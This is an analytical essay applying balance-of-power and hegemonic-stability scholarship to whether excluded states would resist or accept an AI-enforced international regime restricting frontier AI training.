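This could happen without any of the defeated states being foolish. Buying time, declaring neutrality, or letting a neighbor fight could each make sense for a particular government in a particular year. Hui points out that such choices lead to more of the same. Each conquest made Qin stronger, which made the next coalition more dangerous to join and a separate deal more tempting.

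Qi Haixia doubts that domestic reform can explain the difference between China and Europe, and argues that Hui's account seems to confuse cause and effect. In Qi Haixia's view, Qin faced some hostile coalitions but avoided a catastrophic one by keeping other states from seeing it as a common threat. The two explanations are fairly compatible, since Qin needed strength to win its wars and diplomacy to fight them one at a time. But Hui's account implies that a government facing an AI-enforced regime should worry most about the founders' growing capabilities, while Qi Haixia's implies that it should worry about separate offers of chips or computing power that give each outsider a reason to abandon the others.

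Early in the centuries before Qin's rise, according to Qi Haixia, the leading state had to respect the Zhou king, help the other states against outside enemies and refrain from annexing them casually. These expectations rested on kinship and ritual, and they weakened as competition grew fiercer. By Qin's time, wars to annex territory had replaced wars for leadership. The MIRI draft's ban on annexation could weaken in the same way.

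### Land powers and sea powers

Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, report from their earlier statistical research that great powers systematically balanced against land powers that approached hegemony in Europe. They did not balance against weaker leading land powers, or against sea powers whose dominance of the global system posed a comparable threat. Neither Waltz's theory nor the ancient cases would lead one to expect this pattern.

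Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, compared coalitions formed against the leading sea power over the last five centuries with those that included it. They found that balancing was frequent in Europe but much less frequent in the global system. As power at sea became more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller. States also allied with the leading sea power more often than against it, and in larger groups.

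Their explanation is that sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory. Britain in the nineteenth century could blockade a port or seize a colony, but unlike Napoleon's France, it had no army able to occupy Berlin or Moscow. The difference in resistance also favors Walt's theory over Waltz's, because if states reacted to power alone, they should have resisted sea powers as much as comparably dominant land powers.

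The 2010 study compares coalitions, so it provides little evidence about states that armed on their own. A state outside an AI regime might first respond that way, building its own chips and data centers without looking for allies. Even the European record at its most favorable to balancing does not imply that states would respond early. The great powers acted against land powers that were approaching hegemony, so a strong but not yet dominant state could grow for some time before a coalition formed.

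### Soft balancing against the United States

The end of the Cold War left the United States with no equal. Waltz wrote in 1993 that hegemony leads to balance and had done so for centuries, and he later called the imbalance unnatural. He and other realists expected new great powers to emerge as counterweights. In the 2000s Christopher Layne conceded that these predictions had obviously been wrong, but he still thought the reasoning behind them was correct and suggested that China's rise might gradually be fulfilling them.

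Governments did complain about American dominance. In 1999 the French foreign minister, Hubert Védrine, declared that the whole of French foreign policy aimed at a world with several poles, according to Kaufman and colleagues. But France remained an American ally and led no military coalition against Washington. In its 2002 National Security Strategy, the US government spoke of creating "a balance of power that favors human freedom". Kaufman and colleagues read this partly as an attempt to present American dominance as a grand coalition of all the great powers, in which none had anything to fear. Other great powers did not see it that way. MIRI makes a similar appeal in its case for a coalition against superintelligence.

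The political scientists Robert Pape and T. V. Paul argued in 2005 that other states were opposing American power through what they called soft balancing, which means using diplomacy, international institutions, law or economic pressure to obstruct a stronger power without challenging it militarily. The usual example is from 2003, when France, Germany and Russia opposed the invasion of Iraq at the United Nations and Turkey's parliament refused to let American ground troops attack from Turkey.

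Paul also argued that China, France, Germany, India and Russia had mostly given up balancing by arms and alliances because they did not fear that the United States would take away their sovereignty. He considered that fear necessary for military balancing. If he is right, the calm after 1991 shows how major powers treat a hegemon that they do not expect to conquer or control them, but it is poor evidence of how they would treat one that claimed the right to shut down their laboratories. Wohlforth argues instead that the American lead was too large for balancing to be worth attempting. If so, the same calm might return under a strong enough regime.

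Critics objected that soft balancing was a new name for ordinary politics. Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander, quoted by Kaufman and colleagues, found it "identical to traditional diplomatic friction". The worry is that scholars who expected balancing stretched the term to cover whatever they could find. *Hard Times for Soft Balancing* (Brooks and Wohlforth 2005) also rejected the concept as an account of how states were responding to the United States. A government may be acting for reasons unrelated to American power when it opposes a war because its voters do, or sells weapons to an American adversary because its arms makers need the orders.

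The critics have the stronger argument unless soft balancing predicts different behavior from ordinary disagreement, which it could. If states were reacting to American power, they should obstruct the United States more as it grows stronger, do so across unrelated issues, and accept some harm to their own interests. If they only disagreed about Iraq, the obstruction should end once that dispute is settled. The same problem would arise with an AI-enforced regime. A country that voted against foreign inspections might want to weaken the founders, or it might only want to protect one company's trade secrets. An observer would need to see whether the country dropped its opposition once the regime protected those secrets.

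### Is the United States still unrivaled?

Scholars disagree about whether there is still a single dominant power to balance against. According to *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, a study of systems with three great powers, Brooks and Wohlforth were among those arguing in 2023 that the world was still unipolar, with the United States as the only top-rank power, especially because of its technological lead. The study counts China, Russia and the United States as great powers. It argues that states balance primarily against existing military strength and treats population and wealth as inputs to that strength, so Russia ranks with much richer states because of the forces it already has.

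*The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023), an exchange about Brooks and Wohlforth's argument, includes a different objection. The critic grants that the United States can balance against any single country more easily than that country can balance against it. But he argues that the existence of balancing shows how power is distributed, regardless of its intensity. He points to the United States struggling to meet its commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at once, despite a defense budget near $1 trillion, and working to enlist India and Japan against China. He also doubts that the American technological lead would decide a war with China.

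This is good evidence that China matters, but weaker evidence that unipolarity is over, because a dominant state may also recruit allies to hold back a rising one and may overspend because it has too many commitments. Defense Priorities describes a related policy dispute. Supporters of American primacy consider it stable, while supporters of restraint believe that pursuing primacy leads to overextension and provokes other powers to balance.

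China has greatly expanded its navy and nuclear arsenal since the 1990s. If it did so mainly to check the United States, the buildup counts as internal balancing even under Kaufman and colleagues' strict rule. Russia is harder to classify because it has rearmed to fight Ukraine, and those weapons would count under the rule only if Russia also meant them to limit American power.

The partnership between Russia and China stops short of a full alliance. They declared a friendship without limits in February 2022, but their 2001 treaty commits them to consult in a crisis, not to fight for each other. Russia and North Korea went further in 2024 with a mutual defense treaty, and North Korean troops later fought on Russia's side. When American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Russia and China condemned the attack but did not send forces to defend Iran, although both had close ties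 with it. The AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing agreed on in 2026 does not settle whether China is balancing against the United States, since rivals often negotiate while they arm.

China now seems to be balancing against the United States, mostly by its own efforts, with Russia's support where their interests overlap. This response took far longer than the theory's defenders expected. An observer in 2001, ten years after the Soviet collapse, would have concluded that no state was balancing militarily against the United States, and by 2026 that conclusion would look premature. Ten years could also be too short to judge whether states will balance against an AI-enforced regime.

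### Which precedent fits an AI-enforced regime?

A regime that only controlled chip sales would be closer to a sea power than to a land power, because it would decide who could buy an important product but would not send anyone across a border. The comparison is imperfect, since leading sea powers attracted partners by trading with them, whereas this regime would withhold the goods its critics wanted most.

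Once the regime sabotaged or bombed data centers, it would look more like a land power, because outsiders would face a force that could act on their own soil. Many governments would see this as the threat to sovereignty that Paul thought was missing after 1991. But the regime would demand much less than Napoleon or Qin did. A state that gave in to it would lose the right to build certain AI systems but keep its territory, government and army, whereas a state that gave in to Qin disappeared. Outsiders would therefore have less reason to risk a war to avoid submitting.

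American conduct since 1991 falls between the two. The United States has repeatedly used force inside other countries without provoking a military coalition of great powers. Most governments could believe that they would not be attacked as Iraq and Iran were. An AI regime would make that harder to believe, because it would claim authority over every country's data centers. Still, a government that did not want to train frontier models might feel safe, and it would then probably respond to a strike on another country's data center much as Russia and China responded to the strike on Iran.

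Some conditions that have helped states balance would be missing under an AI-enforced regime. Weaker states have often caught up by copying the leader's methods, but the regime would exist to stop them from copying AI technology. European states could also count on new powers entering from outside Europe, whereas a joint regime that reached every country would leave no outside powers to enter.

No past hegemon had a technology that could search the whole world for forbidden work and disable it from a distance. Kaufman and colleagues argue that empires grow when rulers find better ways to administer territory and send messages across it, and that such inventions can change a system quickly. AI that monitored data centers could have a similar effect by letting a few governments supervise activity in countries they did not occupy. If so, outsiders may be less able to resist than the historical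 record suggests.

Other differences favor the excluded states. Qin's victims had no nuclear weapons, and modern nationalism makes foreign control harder to maintain than it was for most ancient empires. A joint regime might also be easier to divide than Qin, a single state under one ruler. An outsider such as Russia could use Qin's methods against the two founders by offering one of them a separate deal that harms the other.

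## Can a lead be large enough to make balancing pointless?

No alliance of great powers formed against the United States after 1991, and one explanation is that no such alliance could have succeeded. If that is right, a large enough lead might let the founders of an AI-enforced regime do without other governments' trust, because resistance would look hopeless. William Wohlforth made this argument about American power in 1999, and Davide Fiammenghi later turned it into a general account of how a state's safety changes as it grows stronger. Both wrote about economies and armed forces. A lead in AI could be as large as the American one was, but it might not last as long, and other governments would find it harder to see.

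### Wohlforth's threshold

Wohlforth (1999) argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* that American predominance was durable and peaceful, contrary to the conventional view at the time that it would be brief and prone to conflict. He argued that the main threat to it was the United States failing to stay involved in international affairs. According to Nuno Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* (2011), Wohlforth thought no state was likely to be able to challenge American predominance for many decades.

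Wohlforth returned to the argument in *U.S. Strategy in a Unipolar World* (2002). He writes that every international system has a threshold beyond which the strongest state holds so much power that a counterweight is too costly to attempt. Past that threshold, further growth strengthens the state's position instead of provoking resistance. He sets aside nuclear weapons, democracy and globalization, which might also discourage balancing, to see whether power alone could explain its absence.

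Wohlforth's example is Europe in May 1811. After fifteen years of war, five coalitions against France had failed. Napoleon ruled Spain, Italy, the Low Countries and much of Germany directly, and Austria and Prussia were his satellites. Russia was the only empire besides Britain that could have resisted him, but it was working with him against Britain, partly because Britain opposed its ambitions in Ottoman territory. A sixth coalition won only after Napoleon invaded Russia and the fighting there and in Spain showed that France was weaker than others had thought. Wohlforth believes that a somewhat stronger and less reckless France could have dominated Europe for decades.

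The threshold depends on how hard it is for the other states to combine. Allies give up some independence, and they give up more against a stronger opponent because they have to coordinate more closely. States that worry mostly about their neighbors will be less willing to do this. Wohlforth therefore thinks the threshold is much lower today, when the great powers are widely scattered, than it was in Europe, where they were close together.

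He also stresses how broad the American lead was. Around 2000 the United States spent only 3 to 4 percent of its economy on its armed forces, yet it accounted for 55 percent of all defense spending by the world's seven most powerful states, 80 percent of their military research and development, and 43 percent of their economic production. Earlier leaders had been strong either at sea and in trade or on land, so their rivals could compete in whatever the leader lacked. A regime whose main advantage was AI would have the same weakness. A government that could not match its software might still have missiles, energy or territory that the regime needed. The founders of a joint regime would also be strong in most of these areas, but they would have to be willing to use that strength on the regime's behalf.

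*American Primacy in Perspective* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2002) adds that coalitions have several times stopped a hegemon from emerging, but that subordinate powers have never joined to topple an established one. The second claim is too strong if it includes the ancient world. Babylonia, long under Assyrian rule, allied with the Medes and brought down the Assyrian Empire at the end of the seventh century BCE. But civil conflict had already weakened Assyria, so the case resembles the end of Napoleon's empire, when states turned on the hegemon once it looked beatable.

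An AI-enforced regime would at first lack the advantage of being established. In 2002, anyone who wanted to restore a balance of power had to overturn the existing order. In AI, the existing order lets every government build what it can afford, so the regime would have to change that order to establish itself.

### The dangerous middle range

In *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, Fiammenghi (2011) argues that a state's security, meaning its probability of survival, rises, then falls, then rises again as its share of the system's capabilities grows.

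Any increase in power makes a weak state more secure. Its allies welcome the help, and its rivals do not yet fear it enough to organize. At some point its allies become safe enough that its further growth does little for them and gives it more control over them. Some of them leave, which encourages the rivals. Neutral states begin to worry that if they wait for one side to win, they will have to submit to it. In this middle range, each increase in power makes the state less secure. If it keeps growing, it may become so strong that no coalition could defeat it. The others then bandwagon, and its security rises quickly.

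Fiammenghi puts the first turning point at about one third of the system's military resources. He takes the figure from Levy and Thompson's research on European land powers and calls it preliminary. He does not use their data on sea powers because he thinks Portugal and the Netherlands, which they count as past leaders, were never close to hegemony. The second turning point should in principle be 50 percent, since the remaining states together would then be weaker than the leader. He lowers it to about 45 percent because an alliance always loses some strength to friction between its members.

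These numbers are too rough for the founders of an AI regime to use in judging where they stand. Neither includes AI, and the first may not apply to a regime that controls only chip sales. Fiammenghi also expects the first turning point to be higher in a system with two great powers, because each already holds such a large share.

His way of judging success carries over more easily. He measures it by how secure the leader is, not by how many states oppose it. Denmark and Saxony sided with Napoleon, but their choices mattered far less than those of Austria, Britain and Russia. Germany was stronger in 1908 than in 1887 but less secure. By this measure, a regime with 150 members could still be in the dangerous middle range if Russia was determined and able to resist it.

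The United States and its allies would probably need several years to build up chip controls, intelligence and the ability to disable data centers, and China would see it happening. For much of that time the bloc would be strong enough to alarm outsiders but too weak to make resistance pointless, and an outsider might consider attacking before the bloc got any stronger.

The United States avoided this problem after the Cold War. The Soviet Union kept a rough balance with it for decades and then collapsed, leaving other states too far behind to catch up. Fiammenghi thinks this unplanned jump past the second turning point explains why no state balanced against the United States. The United States and China could make a similar jump by agreeing to a joint regime. Each would hold the other in check until they signed, and afterwards the remaining states would face both. But signing would not give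 the two countries a working inspection system or the location of every chip cluster, so they might still need years to turn their combined strength into control over AI.

Fiammenghi points out that his curve has no time dimension and a state can move along it in either direction. If China left a joint regime, the American-led remainder could fall back into the middle range at once. The founders could also choose not to cross the middle range. After 1815 Britain did not seek territory in Europe, so it could side with France against Russia in the 1830s and with Russia against France in 1840. A regime that relied on chip controls alone would be similarly restrained, but it could do little to stop a government that already had enough chips.

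### Does predominance last?

Forecasts that other states would balance against the United States failed, but Layne thinks balancing was only delayed and does not conclude that a large enough lead is permanent. He gives three reasons why the forecasts failed. Other major powers felt pressure to align with the United States as well as to balance against it. Russia, China, Germany and Japan all had internal problems that held them back. And the forecasters had not understood that an established hegemon is harder to balance against than a rising one. Layne admits that balance-of-power theory cannot predict how long the delay will last.

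This makes the theory hard to refute, but Layne also describes an early sign of balancing that we can look for, which he calls economic prebalancing. A state may first close the economic and technological gap and build up its forces later, to avoid provoking the hegemon too early. Layne thought in 2006 that China was doing this. He read Beijing's talk of a "peaceful rise" as a sign that its leaders feared an American attack before they could turn their economy's potential into military power. Someone who counts only weapons and alliances can't distinguish a state that is preparing in this way from one that has given up.

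The record since then partly supports him. In 2002 Brooks and Wohlforth doubted that China could close the gap. Half its workers were in agriculture, most of its weapons were decades old, and the United States had spent more than twenty times as much on technological development in the 1990s. They cited a Chinese intelligence agency's estimate that in 2020 China would have between slightly more than a third and slightly more than half of American capabilities. China has since become the second-largest economy, modernized its forces and trained AI models close to the best American ones. Brooks and Wohlforth had also invited readers in 2002 to test American dominance by any measure of power they liked. In *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023), they still see a unipolar world but concede that this test no longer works and that the United States has become less dominant.

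The American lead therefore seems to have discouraged open balancing for about two decades without stopping the strongest outsider from preparing to balance. How much this matters for an AI regime depends on its purpose. Plan A delays superintelligence by ten years, so its founders would not need to stay ahead forever, but they would need to know what would happen when their lead ended. An outsider that expected to be stronger in year eleven could comply for ten years while preparing.

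An AI-enforced regime would also directly obstruct prebalancing. The United States traded with China while China caught up, but the regime would exist to keep outsiders from catching up in AI. Outsiders could still build power plants, chip factories and missiles, some of which would help them later.

A leader can also lose its position by losing interest. Kupchan (2002), in *Hollow Hegemony or Stable Multipolarity?*, agrees that no single country was likely to match American power for decades, but he objects that Wohlforth ignores whether a state is willing to use its power. After 1815 Britain and Russia were much stronger than Austria, Prussia and France but treated them as near equals, and the system worked as if it had five great powers. Kupchan expected Americans to tire of foreign commitments, pointing out that the United States left Somalia after losing soldiers there and afterwards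 relied almost entirely on air power in its interventions. An outsider that could not defeat an AI regime might try to outlast its founders' interest in enforcing the rules.

*Theory of Unipolar Politics* gives a more conditional answer. Monteiro argues there that one state's predominance can last in a nuclear world, but that this depends on the leader's strategy and the expected damage from a war with a rising challenger. A war with Russia, or with China outside a bloc, would include nuclear retaliation, so an AI lead would have to be very large to make their resistance hopeless.

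### When does resistance pay?

A simple model helps to separate the size of a lead from its effect. Let *x* be the outsider's capabilities and *y* the regime's. (These letters have nothing to do with the costs in Schweller's formula.) The outsider's chance of prevailing is

*p* = *x*^*m* / (*x*^*m* + *y*^*m*)

Economists call this a contest function. The exponent *m* measures how decisive superiority is. When *m* is 1, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the capabilities, and when *m* is larger, the stronger side's chance exceeds its share. The table gives the outsider's chance for several values of *m*.

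| Outsider's share of capabilities | *m* = 1 | *m* = 2 | *m* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.2% | 0.02% |
| 20% | 20% | 5.9% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 30% | 15.5% | 3.3% |
| 40% | 40% | 30.8% | 16.5% |

In an invented example, prevailing is worth 1 to the outsider, losing is worth 0, resisting subtracts 0.05 whatever the result, and living under the regime is worth 0.1. An outsider with 20 percent of the capabilities expects 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 from resisting when *m* is 1, which is better than accepting the regime. If *m* is 4, the same outsider expects about −0.05, which is worse. With these values, resisting is the better choice only when *m* is below about 1.25, so a government's guess about how decisive superiority would be matters as much as its estimate of the regime's strength.

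The outcome also depends on how the regime treats those who accept it, and harsh enough treatment can cancel the effect of an overwhelming lead. If life under the regime were worth 0.3, the outsider would accept even when *m* is 1. If it were worth −0.1, the outsider would resist even when *m* is 4, because a hopeless struggle worth −0.05 would still be better.

The last result depends on the assumption that submitting can be worse than losing. This could be true for a government that expected the regime to disarm it and then overthrow it anyway. Suppose instead that a losing state lives under the regime on the same terms as one that accepted from the start. With *m* at 4, resistance would then make sense only if life under the regime were worth less than about −12. A hopeless fight attracts only a state that thinks compliance will not protect it, so the founders would have a strong reason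 to treat compliant states visibly better than resisters.

The model doesn't account for whether the founders are willing to use their capabilities. Kupchan's point is that those they are unwilling to use should not count in *y*. The model also treats prevailing as a single event, although an outsider could prevail in different ways that call for different values of *m*. The regime's superiority might be very decisive if the outsider had to defend every data center against attack. But if the outsider only had to keep one hidden cluster running long enough to finish a training run, the regime would have to find every site, and even a large advantage might not be enough.

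### How large would an AI lead be?

The founders could have an enormous lead in chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers. A coalition that controlled these data centers and chip production could hold far more than 45 percent of the world's AI chips.

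But the share of chips overstates the lead, because using an AI model takes much less hardware than training one. According to Barnett, a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train and only a few to run. Anyone can download the largest open-weight models, whose parameters take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. An outsider with few chips could therefore run a capable model that it could never have trained. The founders' real advantage would be models that no outsider had, and enough hardware to run very many copies at once.

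The gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is a useful measure of how far behind outsiders are. An outsider that trains nothing itself can still use what others have released, so it should not be much further behind than the open-weight models are. But a model can match another on published tests and do worse on unfamiliar tasks, and intelligence agencies may use systems that never appear in any public ranking. A regime would probably also forbid developers to release new open-weight models, and the gap would then be a poor guide to how far outsiders had fallen behind.

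Barnett's analysis raises another difficulty, which is that a large enough absolute number of untracked chips threatens a regime of this kind even if they are a tiny share of the total. A state with 1 percent of the world's AI chips could defeat the regime's purpose if those chips were hidden and could train a dangerous model, even though the state would look hopelessly weak in a contest function.

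To make balancing pointless, a lead in AI must also give the enforcer the ability to stop other states. Evaluators test the hacking skills of AI systems in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a system tries to break into step by step. Completing a long attack there shows that a system can combine many skills without human help, but it is much weaker evidence that the system would succeed against a government that expects an attack. The government's staff can notice an intruder, disconnect machines and rebuild them, and its most important clusters may have no outside connection at all. An enforcer would also need to know that it had found all of these clusters, and results from a simulated network cannot show whether it could.

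### How quickly could outsiders catch up?

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, and Barnett reports estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored would need about two years to reach the upper training limit. For the same cluster to produce an equally capable model in a week, training would have to become about 100 times more efficient. That would take a little over four years at the slowest estimated rate and about 13 or 14 months at the fastest.

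An outsider's lag in months is a poor guide to how hard it would be to catch up unless we also know whether the slow or the fast estimate is closer. If the outsider is six months behind, the slow estimate implies that the leader's methods need a little over half as much computation as the outsider's for the same result, while the fast estimate implies that they need about an eighth.

The regime would try to slow this progress. The estimates cover years when thousands of researchers had large budgets and often shared their results, whereas Barnett's version of the regime would restrict research that makes training more efficient. He thinks so few people can advance the frontier that others might notice if a government recruited them for a secret project. But restrictions on people would be far less effective if an AI system could do the research itself. Barnett also considers algorithmic progress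 almost impossible to reverse. Founders who could replace lost inspectors and repair broken monitoring systems still could not make researchers forget a better training method.

Outsiders can catch up only if the leader moves more slowly than they do. Under the MIRI draft the founders also stop, so any outsider that kept improving its methods would narrow the gap every year. Plan A lets the founders raise their common limit, so they could stay ahead for longer. Limits on their own AI are the best evidence the founders can offer of harmless intentions, but those limits also let outsiders shrink the lead that is supposed to make resistance pointless.

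### Would outsiders believe in the lead?

A large advantage discourages resistance only if the other side knows about it. In Wohlforth's example, the final coalition against Napoleon formed because his defeats revealed that France was weaker than others had believed. Conversely, an outsider that underestimates a regime's strength may resist and lose.

Suppose that an outsider believes it has 40 percent of the capabilities but really has 20, and that *m* is 4. With the original values it resists, because it thinks it has a 16.5 percent chance of prevailing, when its true chance is 0.4 percent. Doubt about how decisive an AI lead would be can also lead it to resist. Suppose the outsider knows that it has 20 percent of the capabilities but not whether *m* is 1 or 4. With the original values it resists if it is at least about 75 percent sure that *m* is 1. If life under the regime is worth only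 0.02, being about one third sure is enough, because worse terms make it willing to resist at lower odds.

Other governments can count warships from satellite images, but they cannot see what an AI system can do. They can estimate how many chips the founders have, but they cannot infer from this how good the latest training methods are, whether the software can break into a well-defended network, or how many hidden sites it has already found. Public claims would not settle these questions, because the founders would have strong reasons to exaggerate.

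The founders would also have good reasons to keep their best tools secret. An attack through a flaw in a network usually works only until the defender finds and repairs the flaw, so a demonstration may destroy the ability it was meant to prove. In the Second World War, Britain read many of the messages that Germany encrypted with its Enigma machines, and hid this so that Germany would keep using them. The secret helped Britain fight, but it could not persuade the German government that fighting was useless. Covert sabotage of an AI project would have the same drawback, because a target that blamed its own engineers for a failed training run would try again.

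Some demonstrations would harm the regime less. The founders could let foreign experts watch their systems attack a test network, although a skeptical government could answer that its own networks are better. They could privately tell a government where its hidden clusters are. This would prove that they had found those clusters without revealing how, but the government might move them and look for the leak. Disabling a real data center would be harder to dismiss, but it would also show all the other outsiders what the regime could do to them.

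Even a demonstration that everyone believes may not lead to submission. The United States revealed its nuclear advantage in August 1945, and the Soviet Union responded by speeding up its own program and testing a bomb four years later. Stalin could do this because the United States did not stop him. An AI-enforced regime would have to prove both that it was far ahead and that it could keep others from catching up. An outsider that believed only the first would have a reason to catch up as quickly as it could.

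## Would benefits and restraint bring outsiders in?

The founders of an AI-enforced regime could offer other governments protection from dangerous AI and a share of safe AI, and they could limit their own power so that others had less to fear from it. They would then not have to rely on looking unbeatable. In the closest precedent, the United States offered in 1946 to place atomic energy under an international authority, but the Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. Historians still disagree about whether the Soviets would have accepted better terms.

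### Would outsiders gain from enforcement they did not choose?

According to hegemonic stability theory, international order is more stable when one dominant power supplies and enforces it. Eichengreen (1996), in *Hegemonic Stability Theory and Economic Analysis*, calls the economist Charles Kindleberger the theory's father. Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s was so deep because no country stabilized the world economy. A stabilizer would have kept its market open to goods that nobody else would buy, continued lending abroad in bad years, and rescued banks in a panic. Britain had done this before 1914 but was no longer able to, and the United States was able but unwilling.

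Economists call such stability a public good, because no one can exclude a country from its benefits and one country's benefit doesn't reduce another's. Each country would therefore rather let another provide it. Kindleberger concluded that a single leader had to do so.

Robert Gilpin argued in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) that dominant states write the rules of the international system to serve their own interests. Other states go along partly because the dominant state supplies security or a working economy, and partly because it won the last great war. In his view this arrangement does not last, because the costs of dominance rise while wealth and technology spread to other states. Eventually a rising state challenges rules that no longer match the distribution of power, and the usual result is a major war.

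Both accounts could be true of an AI-enforced regime. Limits that prevented a catastrophe would protect everyone, and they would also keep the United States and China in first and second place. Gilpin's point about rising costs also applies. As methods improve, training a dangerous model takes fewer chips, so the founders would have to watch more and smaller sites every year.

Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, distinguishes a benevolent version of the theory, in which the leader pays for the public good, from a coercive one, in which the leader makes others contribute. He points out that both assume states cannot act collectively. If they can, a small group may supply the good without a hegemon.

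An invented example shows why both objections matter here. Suppose that preventing dangerous AI everywhere costs 100 a year, and that the protection is worth 60 each to the United States and China and 10 to each of eight other states. Neither great power would pay 100 alone, but if they split the cost equally, each comes out 10 ahead and the other eight states get their protection free. The two powers could also charge the other states. If they charge 8 each, every other state still gains 2. If they charge 12 each, every other state loses 2, and the two powers pay only 4 between them. The world is equally safe in all three cases, so knowing that a regime supplies safety is not enough to know whether outsiders gain from it.

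The two founders would still have to keep cooperating. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* argues that a few great powers can act as a "group hegemon" only if an institution shapes their behavior, because otherwise they distrust one another and break agreements when it suits them. The Executive Council in the MIRI draft would have to be that institution.

Outsiders would also disagree about how much the regime's protection is worth. Suppose an AI catastrophe would do 100 units of harm to a country, and its government believes the regime cuts the chance of one from 10 percent to 5. The protection is then worth 5 units. If the country loses 2 units by giving up frontier AI and another 2 from the risk that the founders abuse their power, it gains 1 unit overall. A second government faces the same losses but puts the original chance at 2 percent and expects the regime to halve it.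 Its protection is worth only 1 unit, so the regime leaves it 3 units worse off. Both governments are being reasonable, and changing the regime's voting rules would not close the whole gap between them.

Safety gives even a government of the first kind a reason to acquiesce but little reason to sign, because it gets the protection whether or not it joins. Kindleberger's lender of last resort can do its work without small countries, but the founders of an AI regime need their restraint, because a single hidden project anywhere could defeat a ban on superintelligence. A state with no such project has already made the most important contribution, even if it never signs.

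To get more than that, the founders need benefits they can withhold. Critics of hegemonic stability theory objected that free trade is not a public good, since a country can close its market to particular partners. Gowa (1989) argues in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* that the critics overstated their case. For the founders of an AI regime, though, being able to exclude countries from a benefit would be useful, and they could easily withhold chips.

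### Can a dominant power bind itself?

G. John Ikenberry thinks a dominant state can win consent by limiting itself. In *After Victory* (2001), a study of the settlements that followed great wars, he argues that the winner should expect its advantage to shrink with time. It therefore does better to accept institutional limits on its power than to take as much as it can, provided the other states accept an order that will outlast its lead. The weaker states get some protection against being dominated or abandoned, and a regular way to influence the leader. His article *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* uses the same idea to explain why the Western alliances kept their influence after the Soviet threat disappeared, which many realists had not expected.

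He names two conditions that make such a bargain easier. One is a large gap in power, because the leader can then do without short-term gains and the others have more to fear without a deal. An AI-enforced regime would meet this condition. The other is democracy, because outsiders can watch a democracy make decisions and can lobby its politicians. A joint regime would only partly meet this one, because the Chinese Communist Party makes its important decisions in private.

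By Ikenberry's reasoning, the MIRI draft restrains the founders only partly, because it limits their own training runs but gives outsiders no say over the use of force. A coalition that wanted outsiders' consent could require advance approval for force from a wider body that included the states most likely to be targets. This would delay action in an emergency, and a member with a veto could protect a violator. Founders may have to accept some of these constraints anyway. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* predicts that the members of a democratic coalition will demand checks and balances because each would fear being disempowered by the others. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most cognitive work.) Excluded states, however, would have no part in negotiating those checks.

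Realists doubt that institutions bind powerful states at all. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises Ikenberry's book but is skeptical that interlocking institutions effectively limit a hegemon's power. The American record gives him some support. In 1971 President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold without consulting the allies who had built their currencies around that promise. Washington later blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which by December 2019 could no longer hear cases. But NATO has lasted for more than 75 years, and in return for American protection its members have mostly provided bases and cooperation they could have refused. These institutions seem to discourage the leader from breaking its word, though they can't prevent it.

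A leader finds it hard to abandon its own limits largely because it needs other people. The United States needs allied ports, airfields and intelligence, and it needs its own soldiers and officials to obey. AI could reduce each of these needs. If the founders' systems could find hidden data centers, carry out the sabotage and design new weapons, the founders would depend less on the members who had joined to restrain them. A regime whose AI could overpower its members could discard its own limits, and a member that foresaw this would trust those limits less from the start.

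### What could reassurance consist of?

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study a narrower version of this problem. They imagine that the United States alone is about to acquire AI strong enough to threaten other countries' survival, and ask how it could persuade those countries that it would not threaten them. They identify two obstacles. A penalty for breaking its word that looks severe today may be trivial once AI has made the United States far richer and stronger. And even if today's leaders are sincere, power may change their minds, or their successors may not be sincere.

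Their model makes the first obstacle precise. A promise restrains an aggressive government only if the penalty for breaking it, *m*, is at least as large as the gain from exploiting its lead, *V*. If dominance is worth 100 and the damage to its reputation is only 20, an aggressive government promises restraint, waits until it is strong enough and then breaks its word. Spending money in advance to show good faith does not help, because an aggressive government would spend it too, having even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid an early attack. In the basic model, a large enough penalty restrains both kinds of government, but others then cannot tell which kind they face.

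Some of the measures Patell and Guest propose could start soon. American developers could write respect for other states' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. Congress could tighten the rules on covert action, since exceptions in current law might let a president keep most members uninformed indefinitely. Those rules matter for an AI regime because its founders would probably sabotage foreign projects in secret before they bombed any. Patell and Guest consider each of these measures weak but think several together might be enough.

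They also describe three speculative mechanisms that would bind more tightly:

- **Escrow.** The United States would place something valuable, such as a large number of AI chips, in a country it does not control. It could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if it broke its promise.
- **Active shields.** Weapons would have built-in constraints, so that they fired only in response to an attack or stopped working inside certain areas.
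- **Automatic degradation.** A first strike by the United States would trigger the locking or destruction of important American assets, such as the power supply of military data centers.

An AI-enforced regime could not simply copy these, because it would still need to be able to attack some foreign targets. A weapon that fires only in response to aggression could not destroy a data center, unless its designers counted forbidden training as aggression. Geographical limits look more useful. They could keep missiles and drones away from Russia's nuclear forces while leaving data centers within reach, and it is far easier to determine a weapon's location than to determine who attacked first. They would do less to restrain cyber weapons, which can reach a target without physically traveling to it.

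Escrow might suit excluded states best. If India and Brazil hosted some of the founders' chips, they could destroy them if the founders attacked either country. To avoid losing the chips, the founders would have to overpower both countries at once, and spreading the chips over more hosts would make that harder. But the hosts would then hold the hardware that the regime wants to keep from them. They would need a switch that let them destroy the chips without being able to train on them, and the founders would need to trust that no host would use it over an unrelated dispute.

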